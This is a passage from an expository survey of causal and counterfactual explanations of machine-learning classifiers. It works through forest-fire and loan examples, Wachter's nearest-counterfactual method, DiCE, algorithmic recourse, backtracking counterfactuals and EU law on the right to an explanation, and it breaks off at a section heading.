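One fault of the original definition is that sometimes nothing qualifies as an explanation. Suppose either lightning or a dropped match would be enough to start a forest fire, and the questioner considers every context possible, including those without a fire. "Lightning struck" sounds like a good explanation of a fire, but it doesn't qualify because the questioner is not yet certain that there was a fire.

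It can also return irrelevant facts. In another forest, a fire starts if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where benzine has spilled. The questioner knows that there is a fire, that lightning struck, and that nobody dropped a match without benzine being there. For all she knows, there was a match and benzine, only benzine, or neither. The original definition gives her four explanations of the fire:

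- lightning and a match
- lightning and no match
- lightning and benzine
- lightning and no benzine

Lightning by itself is not an explanation, partly because the person asking already knows about it. If there had also been a match and benzine, lightning by itself would not have been an actual cause either, since the fire would have started without it.

In Miller's contrastive version, the lightning disappears and only the additions remain. One of its explanations of why there was a fire rather than no fire is that *no match was dropped, rather than a match being dropped*. McAreavey and Liu rightly call this "seemingly nonsensical", since dropping a match could never have prevented the fire. The definition allows it because it sets a separate condition for each half of the pair. "No match" is part of the explanation "lightning and no match". "A match" is part of an explanation of why there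 is no fire in a hypothetical forest with no lightning, where someone dropped a match but there was no benzine, which the match needed to start a fire. The definition requires the two halves to differ, but it doesn't require that exchanging one for the other would make the fire less likely.

### Two repairs

McAreavey and Liu's first repair uses the definition of explanation that Halpern adopted in 2016. An explanation must now include part of an actual cause, and making the explanation true must guarantee the outcome in every context the questioner considers possible. She no longer has to be certain of the outcome beforehand. In the second forest, the explanations are the lightning, the match and, trivially, the fire itself. The match is the only one she did not already know about. The explanation doesn't need to mention benzine because, in every context she considers possible, benzine is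 present whenever a match is dropped.

In the doctoral thesis in philosophy *Causal Explanations*, Borner (2023) objects to leaving the benzine out of the explanation. The questioner could deduce its presence, but a definition that relies on such deductions tends to "confront human agents with riddles". Halpern's definition also relies on them inconsistently. If the questioner did not already know about the lightning, the match alone would no longer count as an explanation, although she could deduce the presence of benzine just as easily.

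Borner also gives a case in which the definition allows an explanation to include an irrelevant fact. Suppose that Suzy and Billy each hit the bottle only if they are sober, and that we know Billy is sober but are unsure about Suzy. Under Halpern's definition, "they both threw" then explains why the bottle broke. But one of the throws made no difference, either Billy's if Suzy was sober or Suzy's if she was drunk.

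Borner amends the definition so that an explanation may omit part of a cause only if the questioner already believes that part. The match and the benzine must then appear together. The cause must also produce the outcome without help, which in the thesis means that the outcome follows whatever values we give to the variables that are not on an active causal path from the cause to the outcome. McAreavey and Liu's version has a stricter requirement, that the cause produce the outcome in every possible context. Borner also distinguishes *potential* explanations, which the questioner is unsure about, from *actual* ones, which she is certain of.

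McAreavey and Liu turn both definitions into contrastive ones and apply them to the second forest, with "no fire" as the foil:

| Underlying definition | Contrastive explanations of the fire |
|---|---|
| Original Halpern-Pearl (used by Miller) | match rather than no match; no match rather than match; benzine rather than none; no benzine rather than benzine |
| Halpern's later definition | match rather than no match; lightning rather than none; fire rather than no fire |
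| Borner, potential | match rather than no match; benzine rather than none |
| Borner, actual | lightning rather than none; fire rather than no fire |

Both repairs exclude the missing match as an explanation and restore the lightning. They also allow the fire to count as its own explanation, which a ban on citing the outcome would prevent. The contrastive form of Borner's definition loses some of its original advantage because it lists the match and the benzine as separate explanations, when the amendment was made because neither is enough without the other.

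### One definition with a replaceable part

All three contrastive definitions have the same structure. McAreavey and Liu generalise an alternative definition of Miller's so that it works with any definition of plain, non-contrastive explanation. A pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive explanation if X = x is part of a plain explanation of the fact, X = y is part of a plain explanation of the foil in some hypothetical case, x and y differ on every variable in X, and no larger pair meets these conditions. They prove that inserting the original Halpern-Pearl definition gives Miller's definition, and that inserting either of the other two gives the corresponding repair.

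The proofs require the fact and the foil to be incompatible, meaning that they are not both true in any context the questioner considers possible. Miller relied on this assumption in his own proof, and McAreavey and Liu state it as a condition of the theorems. Without it, the modular definition would not ensure that the foil is false. Questions about why a classifier gave an instance one class rather than another always meet the condition, because each instance has only one class.

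This structure makes contrastive explanation depend on plain explanation, as Ruben, Carroll and Strevens hold, so any fault in the plain definition carries over to the contrastive one. McAreavey and Liu conclude that choosing a robust plain definition is crucial. Even with a better plain definition, the modular definition would leave the choice of hypothetical case as open as CAC3 does.

### Later work

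McAreavey and Liu suggest that structural causal models could also describe the counterfactual explanations used in machine learning, with the changed features treated as causes. This would leave open when such causes explain anything and what the distance measures contribute. Mothilal and colleagues had already proposed a definition of explanation to cover both counterfactuals and feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to an output. Chockler and Halpern (2024) observe in *Explaining Image Classifiers* that Mothilal and colleagues claim to use Halpern's definition but do not quite do so. That definition has both a necessity clause and a sufficiency clause.

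*Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (Halpern, 2025) addresses an extreme form of the problem in the bee example. Mathematical facts are true in every causal model, so on the standard definition the questioner already knows all of them and none can be part of an explanation. Halpern solves this by letting the questioner consider "impossible possible worlds", in which a mathematical truth can be false.

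*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) explains the actions of programs that choose what to do based on beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent getting coffee fetches its own card instead of someone else's. The explanation consists of a belief that its own card is available and a preference for using that card, rather than a pair of actual and alternative values. If the questioner names no foil, the answer combines the explanations for all valid foils. A foil is valid only if the agent did not do it but could have done it instead of the actual action at a point where it had to choose between options. This test is narrower than CAC3, which accepts any foil that some intervention could produce.

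## Counterfactual explanations as the nearest input with another outcome

Miller's contrastive causes can involve hypothetical cases far from the actual one, but machine-learning researchers usually look for the nearest case with a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the best-known version of this idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

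They were writing shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they thought the GDPR did little for any of these aims. The regulation mentions an explanation only in Recital 71, which is not legally binding, and its safeguards cover only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Companies would also resist revealing how their systems work, and a description of a network with millions of parameters would mean little to most people.

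Wachter and colleagues therefore suggested describing only how the facts about the person would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she earned £45,000. They wanted people to receive such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when a human was also involved.

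The idea comes from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that q explains why she believes p if she would not have believed p had q been false. If she trusts a colleague only because he is a Capricorn, his star sign explains her trust but does not justify it. Similarly, a counterfactual can explain a classifier's output even when the output is wrong.

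### The objective function

The method needs a model f that returns a number, such as a credit score. Given the actual input x and a target score y′, it looks for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The term (f(x′) − y′)² measures how far the new score is from the target, and d(x, x′) measures how far the new input is from the old one. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. Because the formula takes the maximum over λ, its value is infinite whenever the score misses the target, so a solution's score must equal the target. In practice, a program solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough.

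For the loan rule, let the score be income + savings and the target 10, and measure distance by adding up the changes. If λ is 0.4, the objective is 1.6 for leaving the application at (4, 4), 1.4 for adding 1 to income or savings, and 2 for adding 2 in total. Adding 1 gives the lowest value, but the application is still refused. If λ is 2, the values for the same options are 8, 3 and 2, so the program adds 2 and reaches the target.

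The algorithms that train a neural network by adjusting its weights to fit the data can also search for a counterfactual by adjusting the input while the weights stay fixed. They sometimes get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

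For the distance, they suggest a weighted *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the changes in all features after dividing each one by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people's values from the median value. If five applicants have incomes of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the median is 5, the distances from it are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and the MAD is 1. Dividing each feature's change by its MAD makes features with different units comparable, and a single very rich applicant hardly affects the MAD. Manhattan distance tends to favour solutions that change few features.

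Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they looked for the smallest change that would have given an average prediction. Minimising squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squares of the changes, mostly altered the grade average, because grade averages have a much smaller range than exam scores. One student's grade average fell from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6. With the weighted Manhattan distance, that student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4.

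The counterfactuals for the two black students also changed their race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. Those for the three white students did not change race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not prove race was irrelevant, since a counterfactual shows only some of the features that a decision depends on.

### How the distance changes the explanation

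The refused applicant at (4, 4) could have reached a total of 10 in several ways:

| Changed application | Features changed | Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (6, 4) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 6) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (10, 4) | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Euclidean distance selects (5, 5) because it gives one large change more weight than two small ones. Under unweighted Manhattan distance, (5, 5), (6, 4) and (4, 6) are equally near. Counting changed features excludes (5, 5) but leaves ten applications tied, from (6, 4) to (10, 4) and from (4, 6) to (4, 10).

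The bank might therefore tell the applicant that her income and savings were both slightly too low, that her income was too low, or that her savings were too low. Each explanation describes a change that would have worked, but none includes the rule, which is that the total was too low by 2.

Weights can break the tie, but the explanation then depends on other people's data. Suppose the MAD is 2 for income and 1 for savings. Then (6, 4) is at a distance of 1, (5, 5) at 1.5 and (4, 6) at 2, so the bank tells the applicant to earn more. If we swap the two MADs, the bank tells her to save more, although neither the rule nor her application has changed.

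In the outing table, (freezing, reading) has two nearest counterfactuals, (hot, reading) and (freezing, skiing), because each changes one feature. If the target outcome is the mountain, only (freezing, skiing) remains. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on two standard image datasets, using every possible target class, and concluded that the choice of target is important and that researchers have neglected it.

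### Lewis's closest worlds

Wachter and colleagues describe an ideal counterfactual explanation as a "closest possible world", an idea that Lewis made central to his analysis of conditionals in *Counterfactuals* (1973). Roughly, Lewis counts "if A had been so, C would have been so" as true if C holds in all the worlds most like ours in which A holds. Lewis starts from the antecedent A, whereas the machine-learning method starts from the outcome and searches for an antecedent that would produce it.

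On Lewis's account, the claim "if her income had been higher, the bank would have accepted her" is false, because the bank would have refused the nearest application with a higher income, (5, 4). A method that counts changed features may still return (6, 4), because it searches for the nearest *accepted* application. This result supports only the more specific claim that the bank would have accepted her if her income had been 6.

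Another difference is that, for Lewis, closeness helps determine whether a conditional is true, whereas in machine learning it only determines which of many true conditionals the applicant is told. A full list of feature values describes exactly one input, so "if she had applied with (5, 5), the bank would have accepted her" is true whatever distance we use. The same holds for each of the 66 applications that the rule accepts.

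If we put the machine-learning search into Lewis's form with the outcome as the antecedent, we get "if the bank had accepted her, her application would have been (5, 5)". Lewis excluded this kind of backward reasoning from the standard reading of such conditionals. Wachter and colleagues consider their method closer to Pearl's interventions, because it sets some variables and holds the others constant. It ignores any effect that changing one feature would have on another. They think this is reasonable when people use explanations to check their data for mistakes, because a mistake in one entry need not affect the others.

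### Choosing among valid answers

Researchers have added requirements to narrow the choice. Stefanowski (2026) lists the most common ones in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*. A counterfactual should be *valid* (the model assigns it the desired class) and close to the original input. It should also be *sparse* (change few features), *actionable* (avoid changes the person cannot make) and *plausible* (resemble real data). For an applicant whose salary is fixed, only counterfactuals that change savings alone, such as (4, 6), are actionable. If nobody with an income of 4 has savings of 6, (4, 6) is not plausible. Stefanowski notes that many of these criteria conflict and that no single method is best.

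Choosing the nearest real case from the training data, as *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* does, is one way to guarantee plausibility. This still requires choosing a distance measure. Suppose the only accepted applicants in the data are (8, 7) and (3, 9). The nearest to the applicant at (4, 4) is (8, 7) by Euclidean distance but (3, 9) by Manhattan distance.

Explanations limited to actionable changes help someone who wants to apply again, but they can leave out what she needs to know to contest the decision. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who tells Alice that he would have accepted her with a higher income and two more years of work. He hides the discrimination by not mentioning that he would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

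Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) similarly point out in *Alterfactual Explanations* that "You would have been accepted with a higher income" does not rule out that skin colour mattered too. They suggest also telling people which features made no difference. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that a model's features do not correspond neatly to real-world actions, so whoever selects the explanation has to make subjective choices, which gives decision makers unchecked power.

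Offering several counterfactuals makes the choice less important. The best-known method is DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). Its objective function rewards a set of counterfactuals for reaching the target, staying close to the original input, and differing from one another. To measure how much they differ, DiCE computes the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, this is 1 − 1/(1 + d)².

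With unweighted Manhattan distance, (6, 4) and (4, 6) are 4 apart and have a diversity score of 0.96, while (6, 4) and (5, 5) are 2 apart and score 0.89. All three points are equally close to (4, 4), so the first pair ranks higher because of its diversity score. From that pair, the applicant learns that she could have earned 2 more or saved 2 more, so she learns more about the rule than she would from any single counterfactual.

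Benchmarks confirm that these requirements conflict. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best in every respect. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. CADEX and the method of Wachter and colleagues produced closer counterfactuals, but these sometimes fell where real data are rare. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which model the distribution of the data, produced more plausible counterfactuals.

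### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, such as a photograph with changes too small to see. DeepFool, a method for producing adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". Furman and colleagues include CADEX, short for "constrained adversarial examples", as a method for counterfactual explanation.

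Wachter and colleagues see two practical differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Adversarial methods usually make tiny changes to many features, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and Wachter and colleagues think being possible is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close. But neither difference strictly separates the two. Researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, and the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require it to be unrealistic.

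Timo Freiesleben argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2022) that the two differ formally in two ways. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a counterfactual does not. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original input as possible, while an adversarial example can succeed from farther away.

Misclassification is the clearer test, but the two categories can still overlap. Suppose the bank uses its loan rule to predict who will repay. The applicant borrows 2 from a friend for a day, applies with (4, 6) and gets the loan, though she is no more likely to repay it than before. If she would default, (4, 6) is both a counterfactual explanation of her earlier refusal and an adversarial example. If the rule is the bank's policy rather than a prediction, it has no correct answer to get wrong, so (4, 6) is only a counterfactual.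 The input-output table is the same in both cases, so a definition that uses only the table must classify (4, 6) the same way in both.

### How much the methods disagree

In *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) applied 12 methods to 40 datasets and compared more than 192,000 explanations. They describe the disagreement as "alarmingly high" and attribute it mainly to the dataset's characteristics and the type of algorithm. Someone with several counterfactuals to choose from could pick one that includes or leaves out whichever features they like.

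More recent measurements by Ignatiev and colleagues show how much the methods differ in the number of features they change. One of the methods, Growing Spheres, searches in ever larger regions around the input until it finds another class. The averages for three of the datasets, with 200 instances from each, were:

| Dataset | DiCE | Growing Spheres | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendigits (handwritten digits) | 1.26 | 8.28 | 13.50 |
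| ionosphere (radar signals) | 2.23 | 13.95 | 29.91 |
| ecoli (proteins) | 1.30 | 4.53 | 4.29 |

The high numbers for Wachter and colleagues' method are surprising, since they chose Manhattan distance partly to keep the number of changed features small. Counting changed features may exaggerate the problem, because a tiny change counts as much as a large one.

Methods with different goals should disagree, as the loan rule shows, but some disagreement comes from incomplete searches. One version of DiCE replaces a randomly chosen feature with a value from the training data, then tries two features, then three, and stops as soon as the outcome changes. Hinns and colleagues ran it on US census data with 50 random seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They ran each setting twice, once allowing changes to all features and once forbidding changes to sensitive features such as sex. In 25 of the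 100 pairs of runs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average. An exhaustive search for the fewest changes could never do worse with more features available, so these results must come from DiCE's incomplete search.

This randomness makes it harder to catch a provider that hides embarrassing explanations. In another test, Hinns and colleagues imagined a provider that claims to minimise the number of changed features but secretly avoids sensitive ones. An auditor who checked the first 10 people would have found nothing wrong, but for 8 of the first 100 there was an explanation that changed fewer features.

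A provider can also choose the distance afterwards. In a loan example from the same paper, a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The sparsest of five counterfactuals changes her income and gender. Under Euclidean distance on rescaled features, the nearest one instead changes her income, contract and age, at a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the sparsest. The provider can therefore avoid mentioning gender by citing Euclidean distance, a standard choice. Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should rely more on reproducible and standardised procedures than on detecting manipulation afterwards.

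### What EU law now requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) has made that view out of date. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit agency gave her information that suggested her credit was good, and she went to court to find out how it had assessed her.

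Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that this gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

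The Court came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It wrote that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court left that decision to the Austrian court and did not require counterfactuals. It also did not mention a nearest case or a measure of distance.

A single nearest counterfactual might not be enough, because the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and that the main purpose of the right is to let them contest the decision. If the bank told the applicant at (4, 4) only that savings of 6 would have got her the loan, she would not learn that her income mattered. Telling her that she needed 2 more in total, from income, savings or both, would fit the judgment better.

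## When changing one feature changes others

The nearest-counterfactual methods change some entries on an application and leave the others alone. In life, features affect one another, and people who earn more usually save more. Suppose the refused applicant's savings depend on her income:

savings = income/2 + 2

The 2 is a deposit she made when she opened her account. Her income of 4 gives her savings of 4, so her application is still (4, 4), and the bank still requires a total of 10. In this section, income and savings can also be fractional.

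### Three questions about one applicant

"What would have got me accepted?" can now mean three different things:

- What would the program output if someone changed the income on the form and nothing else? Savings stay at 4, so the income has to be at least 10 − 4 = 6.
- What would happen if she found a better-paid job? Her savings would rise too, and the total would be income + income/2 + 2. This reaches 10 when 1.5 × income = 8, so an income of about 5.33 is enough, with savings of about 4.67.
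- What would have had to be different beforehand for the bank to have accepted her? She might have had a better job, a larger deposit, or both, so this question has no single answer.

The figure of 6 describes only the program, so it is correct however the applicant manages her money, but 5.33 also requires the savings equation to be true of her. With an income of 6 she would normally have savings of 5, so the edited form (6, 4) describes her only if she earns more and then gets rid of some savings.

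### Recourse by intervention

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice to applicants should account for how changing one feature changes others. In their example, a bank grants a loan when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved. If only one of these changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 would also bring her savings to $28,000, which is enough to get the loan.

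Their method searches for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. It treats an action as an intervention in a structural causal model, but first infers the background facts about this applicant, such as the deposit of 2, so that the predicted consequences apply to her. The effort includes only the changes she makes herself, so it excludes the savings that follow from a raise.

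Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual generally produces the profile it describes only if the changed features affect no other features. In the loan rule, "save 2 more" meets this condition because nothing depends on savings. "Earn 2 more" does not meet it, but this is harmless because her total would be 11.

Editing the form can also understate the income she needs. Suppose better-paid jobs are all in an expensive city, so that savings = 6 − income/2. Her application is (4, 4) as before, and editing the form still gives a required income of 6. But if she took a job that paid 6, her savings would fall to 3, her total would be 9, and the bank would refuse her again. She would need an income of 8.

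Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. One 32-year-old man could get a better risk rating by waiting six years, according to the nearest counterfactual, or by waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, according to their method. For 50 people with bad ratings, following the nearest counterfactual took 39% more effort on average with one type of classifier and 65% more with another. The new method searches all feasible actions for the one that takes the least effort, so the nearest counterfactual could not have taken less. The experiment therefore measures only the size of the difference, in a causal model that Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data themselves.

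The income the applicant needs also depends on the kind of action that changes her savings. If she fixes her savings at 5, she needs an income of 5. If her family gives her 1 and she keeps saving as before, an income of 4.67 is enough, because the gift adds to what she saves from her income. Some features, such as a credit score, can change only as a result of other changes. A method that forbids any change to features a person cannot directly control would miss such changes.

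The main weakness of this approach is that hardly anyone knows the true causal model, as Karimi and colleagues admit. Perhaps the applicant's income does not affect her savings, and her parents' wealth determines both (income = wealth, savings = wealth/2 + 2). The bank would see the same applications as before. But a raise to 5.33 would leave her savings at 4 and her total at 9.33, so advice based on the wrong model would fail. Karimi and colleagues reply that ignoring causes also requires an assumption, either that features are independent or that people can hold them fixed without extra effort. They suggest calling the older methods "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual", because those methods leave out causal structure.

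### Backtracking counterfactuals

In a deterministic model, nothing could have been different unless the causal laws or the starting conditions had been different. An intervention changes a law. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops the alternative, which keeps every law and changes the starting conditions.

They illustrate the difference with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not shot. An intervention overrides the law that he shoots on the captain's signal, as if his rifle had jammed, and the second rifleman still kills the prisoner. Backtracking keeps that law, so if the first rifleman did not shoot, the captain did not signal and the court gave no order. The second rifleman then does not shoot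 either, and the prisoner lives.

We can ask whether the bank would have accepted the loan applicant if her savings had been 5. An intervention leaves her income at 4, for a total of 9, so the answer is no. With backtracking, the answer depends on why her savings were higher. An income of 6 would explain the higher savings and bring the total to 11, so the bank would have accepted her. A deposit of 3 would also explain them, but her income would still be 4 and the total 9, so the bank would have rejected her.

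To choose between such stories, von Kügelgen and colleagues introduce a *backtracking conditional*. This is a probability for each possible set of starting conditions, given the actual ones. It can fall with distance, for example in proportion to exp(−distance). The modeller has to choose it, and different choices give different answers. Suppose we ask what the starting conditions would have been if the bank had accepted her:

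| What would have differed | Income | Deposit | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 5.33 | 2 | (5.33, 4.67) |
| Deposit only | 4 | 4 | (4, 6) |
| Both | 4.92 | 2.62 | (4.92, 5.08) |

The first row is closest by Manhattan distance between starting conditions, and the third is closest by squared Euclidean distance. The edited form (6, 4) is much farther away by either measure, because producing it would require starting with an income of 6 and a deposit of only 1.

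Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose using backtracking counterfactuals for explanation. On their definition, "x rather than x*" explains why the classifier gave one class rather than another if x* is the input most likely to have led to the other class. They recommend this approach for understanding or contesting a decision, and interventions for changing one. Psychologists have found a similar division in ordinary reasoning. People tend to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, but mostly don't when asked about its effects.

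Backtracking requires less causal knowledge than intervention because it depends only on how the starting conditions determine the features, not on which feature affects which. It therefore gives the same applications whether the applicant's income raises her savings or her parents' wealth raises both. For the same reason, she cannot use it to find out whether a raise would help.

Later work builds on both readings. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) generates explanations by changing background variables and leaving all the equations unchanged. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defines causation so that it can permit or forbid backtracking, depending on which variables are held fixed.

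### Explanations for someone who wants to act

Even a correct causal claim can mislead someone who doesn't know its assumptions. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that an income of 6 and a deposit of 2 are sufficient for a loan. She would have savings of 5, and the bank would accept her. But she may conclude that her savings don't matter and spend 2 of them. Her total would then be 9, and the bank would refuse her.

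Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, therefore distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency:

- Values are *weakly sufficient* for an outcome if setting them produces it, provided that nobody intervenes on anything else. An income of 6 with a deposit of 2 is weakly sufficient for the loan.
- Values are *directly sufficient* if setting them produces the outcome whatever the other features are. An income of 10 is directly sufficient, since the applicant could then spend everything she has saved. Logicians use this notion when they define sufficient reasons for a classifier's decision.
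- Values are *strongly sufficient* along a set of variables if they produce the outcome as long as nobody interferes with that set. An income of 6 with a deposit of 2 is strongly sufficient along savings.

Beckers defines a *sufficient explanation* as strongly sufficient values together with the variables that people must leave alone. It is good if no other explanation that is true of the case has fewer values or fewer such variables. The applicant would then learn that her income and deposit are enough if she keeps saving as before.

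A *counterfactual explanation* combines two sufficient explanations, one for the actual outcome and one for a different outcome, with the same background values and protected variables. For example, the bank refused the applicant because her income was 4 rather than 5.33, given her deposit of 2 and provided that her savings keep following her income. Sufficient explanations are weaker because they need only the explanation for the actual outcome, so she can learn from them what secures an outcome but not what would change it.

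Beckers gives his own definition of actual causes, which places them between sufficient and counterfactual explanations. He counts "x rather than x′" as an actual cause if x is part of a good sufficient explanation and replacing x with x′ would make that explanation worse. Every counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause, but not every actual cause is part of a counterfactual explanation. If lightning and a dropped match would each have started a forest fire alone, his definition counts them as separate causes, while Halpern's does not.

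Suppose the bank approves a loan for someone with an income of 10 and savings of 7. If her income fell to 9, her savings would fall to 6.5 and the bank would still accept her, so "10 rather than 9" is not a counterfactual explanation of the decision. But it is an actual cause in Beckers's sense, because an income of 10 is enough by itself to get the loan and an income of 9 is not. She can't learn from this how to change the decision, but it is useful to know if she is considering a job that pays 9, because she could then no longer spend all her savings and still get the loan.

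Beckers uses the example of a fire to show why factors that are merely parts of sufficient explanations are poor guides to action. A short circuit starts a fire, the sprinklers put it out, and the building survives. The fire set off the sprinklers, so it is part of a good sufficient explanation of the building's survival, but starting fires is a bad way to protect buildings. The absence of a fire would have explained the survival better, without relying on the sprinklers, so the fire is not an actual cause of the survival.

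Counterfactual explanations can fail too. In another of Beckers's examples, two people screen job applicants, and one rejects everyone who is religious while the other rejects everyone who isn't. A religious applicant would still have been rejected if she had not been religious, so a test that changes only her religion and lets the effects follow detects no discrimination. Under his definition, her religion is a cause of the rejection, through the first screener's decision.

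These distinctions disappear when no feature affects another. Beckers proves that the three kinds of sufficiency are then equivalent, and that counterfactuals that hold the other features fixed are equivalent to those that let them change in response. Every part of a good sufficient explanation is then also an actual cause in his sense. A classifier considered by itself has no effects between features, which is why the loan rule gave only one answer, 6, before the savings equation was added. Beckers's results assume a fully known, deterministic causal model, which a bank is unlikely to have.

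### Two research fields and one word

Statisticians and economists also use counterfactuals, mostly to estimate the effects of treatments and policies. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part did not happen. Researchers in causal inference choose the "if" and estimate the "then", for instance how many more people buy a product after seeing an advertisement. In explainable AI, researchers start with the "then", such as an invitation to a job interview, and look for an "if" that would produce it, such as a CV that mentions Python.

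Causal inference and explainable AI also use different evidence. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so causal inference usually estimates averages over groups and relies on assumptions about how the data arose. In explainable AI, we can rerun a program on as many edited CVs as we like and find exactly how its output for one person would change, but the results only tell us about the program's output.

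Shmueli and colleagues classify the relationships in causal inference as causal and those in explainable AI as correlational. That classification is right about the link between a CV and the applicant's ability, which the program may have learned from correlation alone, but it is misleading about the link between the CV and the program's output, because editing the CV changes the output. They themselves write that a counterfactual explanation describes what causes the model to make a prediction.

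### Does explanation need a causal model of the world?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise" and that correct explanation requires the true causal model. Karimi sorts the field's questions into six kinds: two about where the data come from, two about how the AI model works, and two about why it made a decision and when it would have decided differently. Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches the true causal model, and offers a proof that anyone with a different causal model must get at least one of the six wrong.

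The proof assumes that the six questions are enough to tell any two causal models apart. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption and the definition of accuracy. It does not establish which question a person using the wrong model would answer incorrectly. Someone could be mistaken about why applicants have the savings they do and still know exactly how the bank's program treats them.

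In the appendix, Karimi makes the stronger claim that without the true causal model, nobody can accurately work out how a decision would have differed with another input. If "causal model" means a model of the world, the loan rule is a counterexample. Anyone with access to the program can enter (5, 5) and see that it accepts, without knowing anything about how people save.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already explained why this works. They distinguish a person's true features from the inputs someone enters into the program. The inputs cause the output, and we need no other causal knowledge to explain it, even if the true features affect one another.

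They also show that using relationships from the world can make an explanation of the program worse. Their example is a program that outputs its first input and ignores the second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. Shapley values divide credit among the inputs for the difference between an output and the average output. The ignored input gets half the credit if we compute these values using the correlation in the data, but correctly gets none if we vary each input separately.

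Karimi could accept much of this reply. The position paper uses "the model's SCM" (structural causal model) for questions about internal workings and "the world's SCM" for questions about the data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also treats explanations of a computation as causal, with the causal structure coming from the computational model. So an explanation of a program can be causal without requiring a causal model of the world. The necessity claim is plausible only if "the true causal model" means the model of whatever the question is about.

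Karimi's case is much stronger for questions about action. We can't reliably answer "How can I change my loan rejection?" without knowing something about how income affects savings. Karimi presents the true causal model as an ideal to approximate, and concedes that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose.

An approximate model of the world has its own risks. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) warns that two causal models can fit the same data yet lead to opposite explanations of the same classifier, each with apparent certainty. But leaving the world out is safe only if readers know it has been left out. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) observes that explanations of AI models describe the model by default, and criticises presenting them as explanations of real-world events. A bank can calculate the 6 from its own rule, but it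 needs evidence about what an applicant would save before it tells her that 5.33 is enough.

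## Contrastive explanations as smallest sets of features

A bank that wants to explain only its program can leave out how applicants earn and save. It can also leave out the figures and name just the features that mattered. Logicians define explanations of classifiers this way, as sets of features rather than changed inputs.

### Sufficient reasons and CXps

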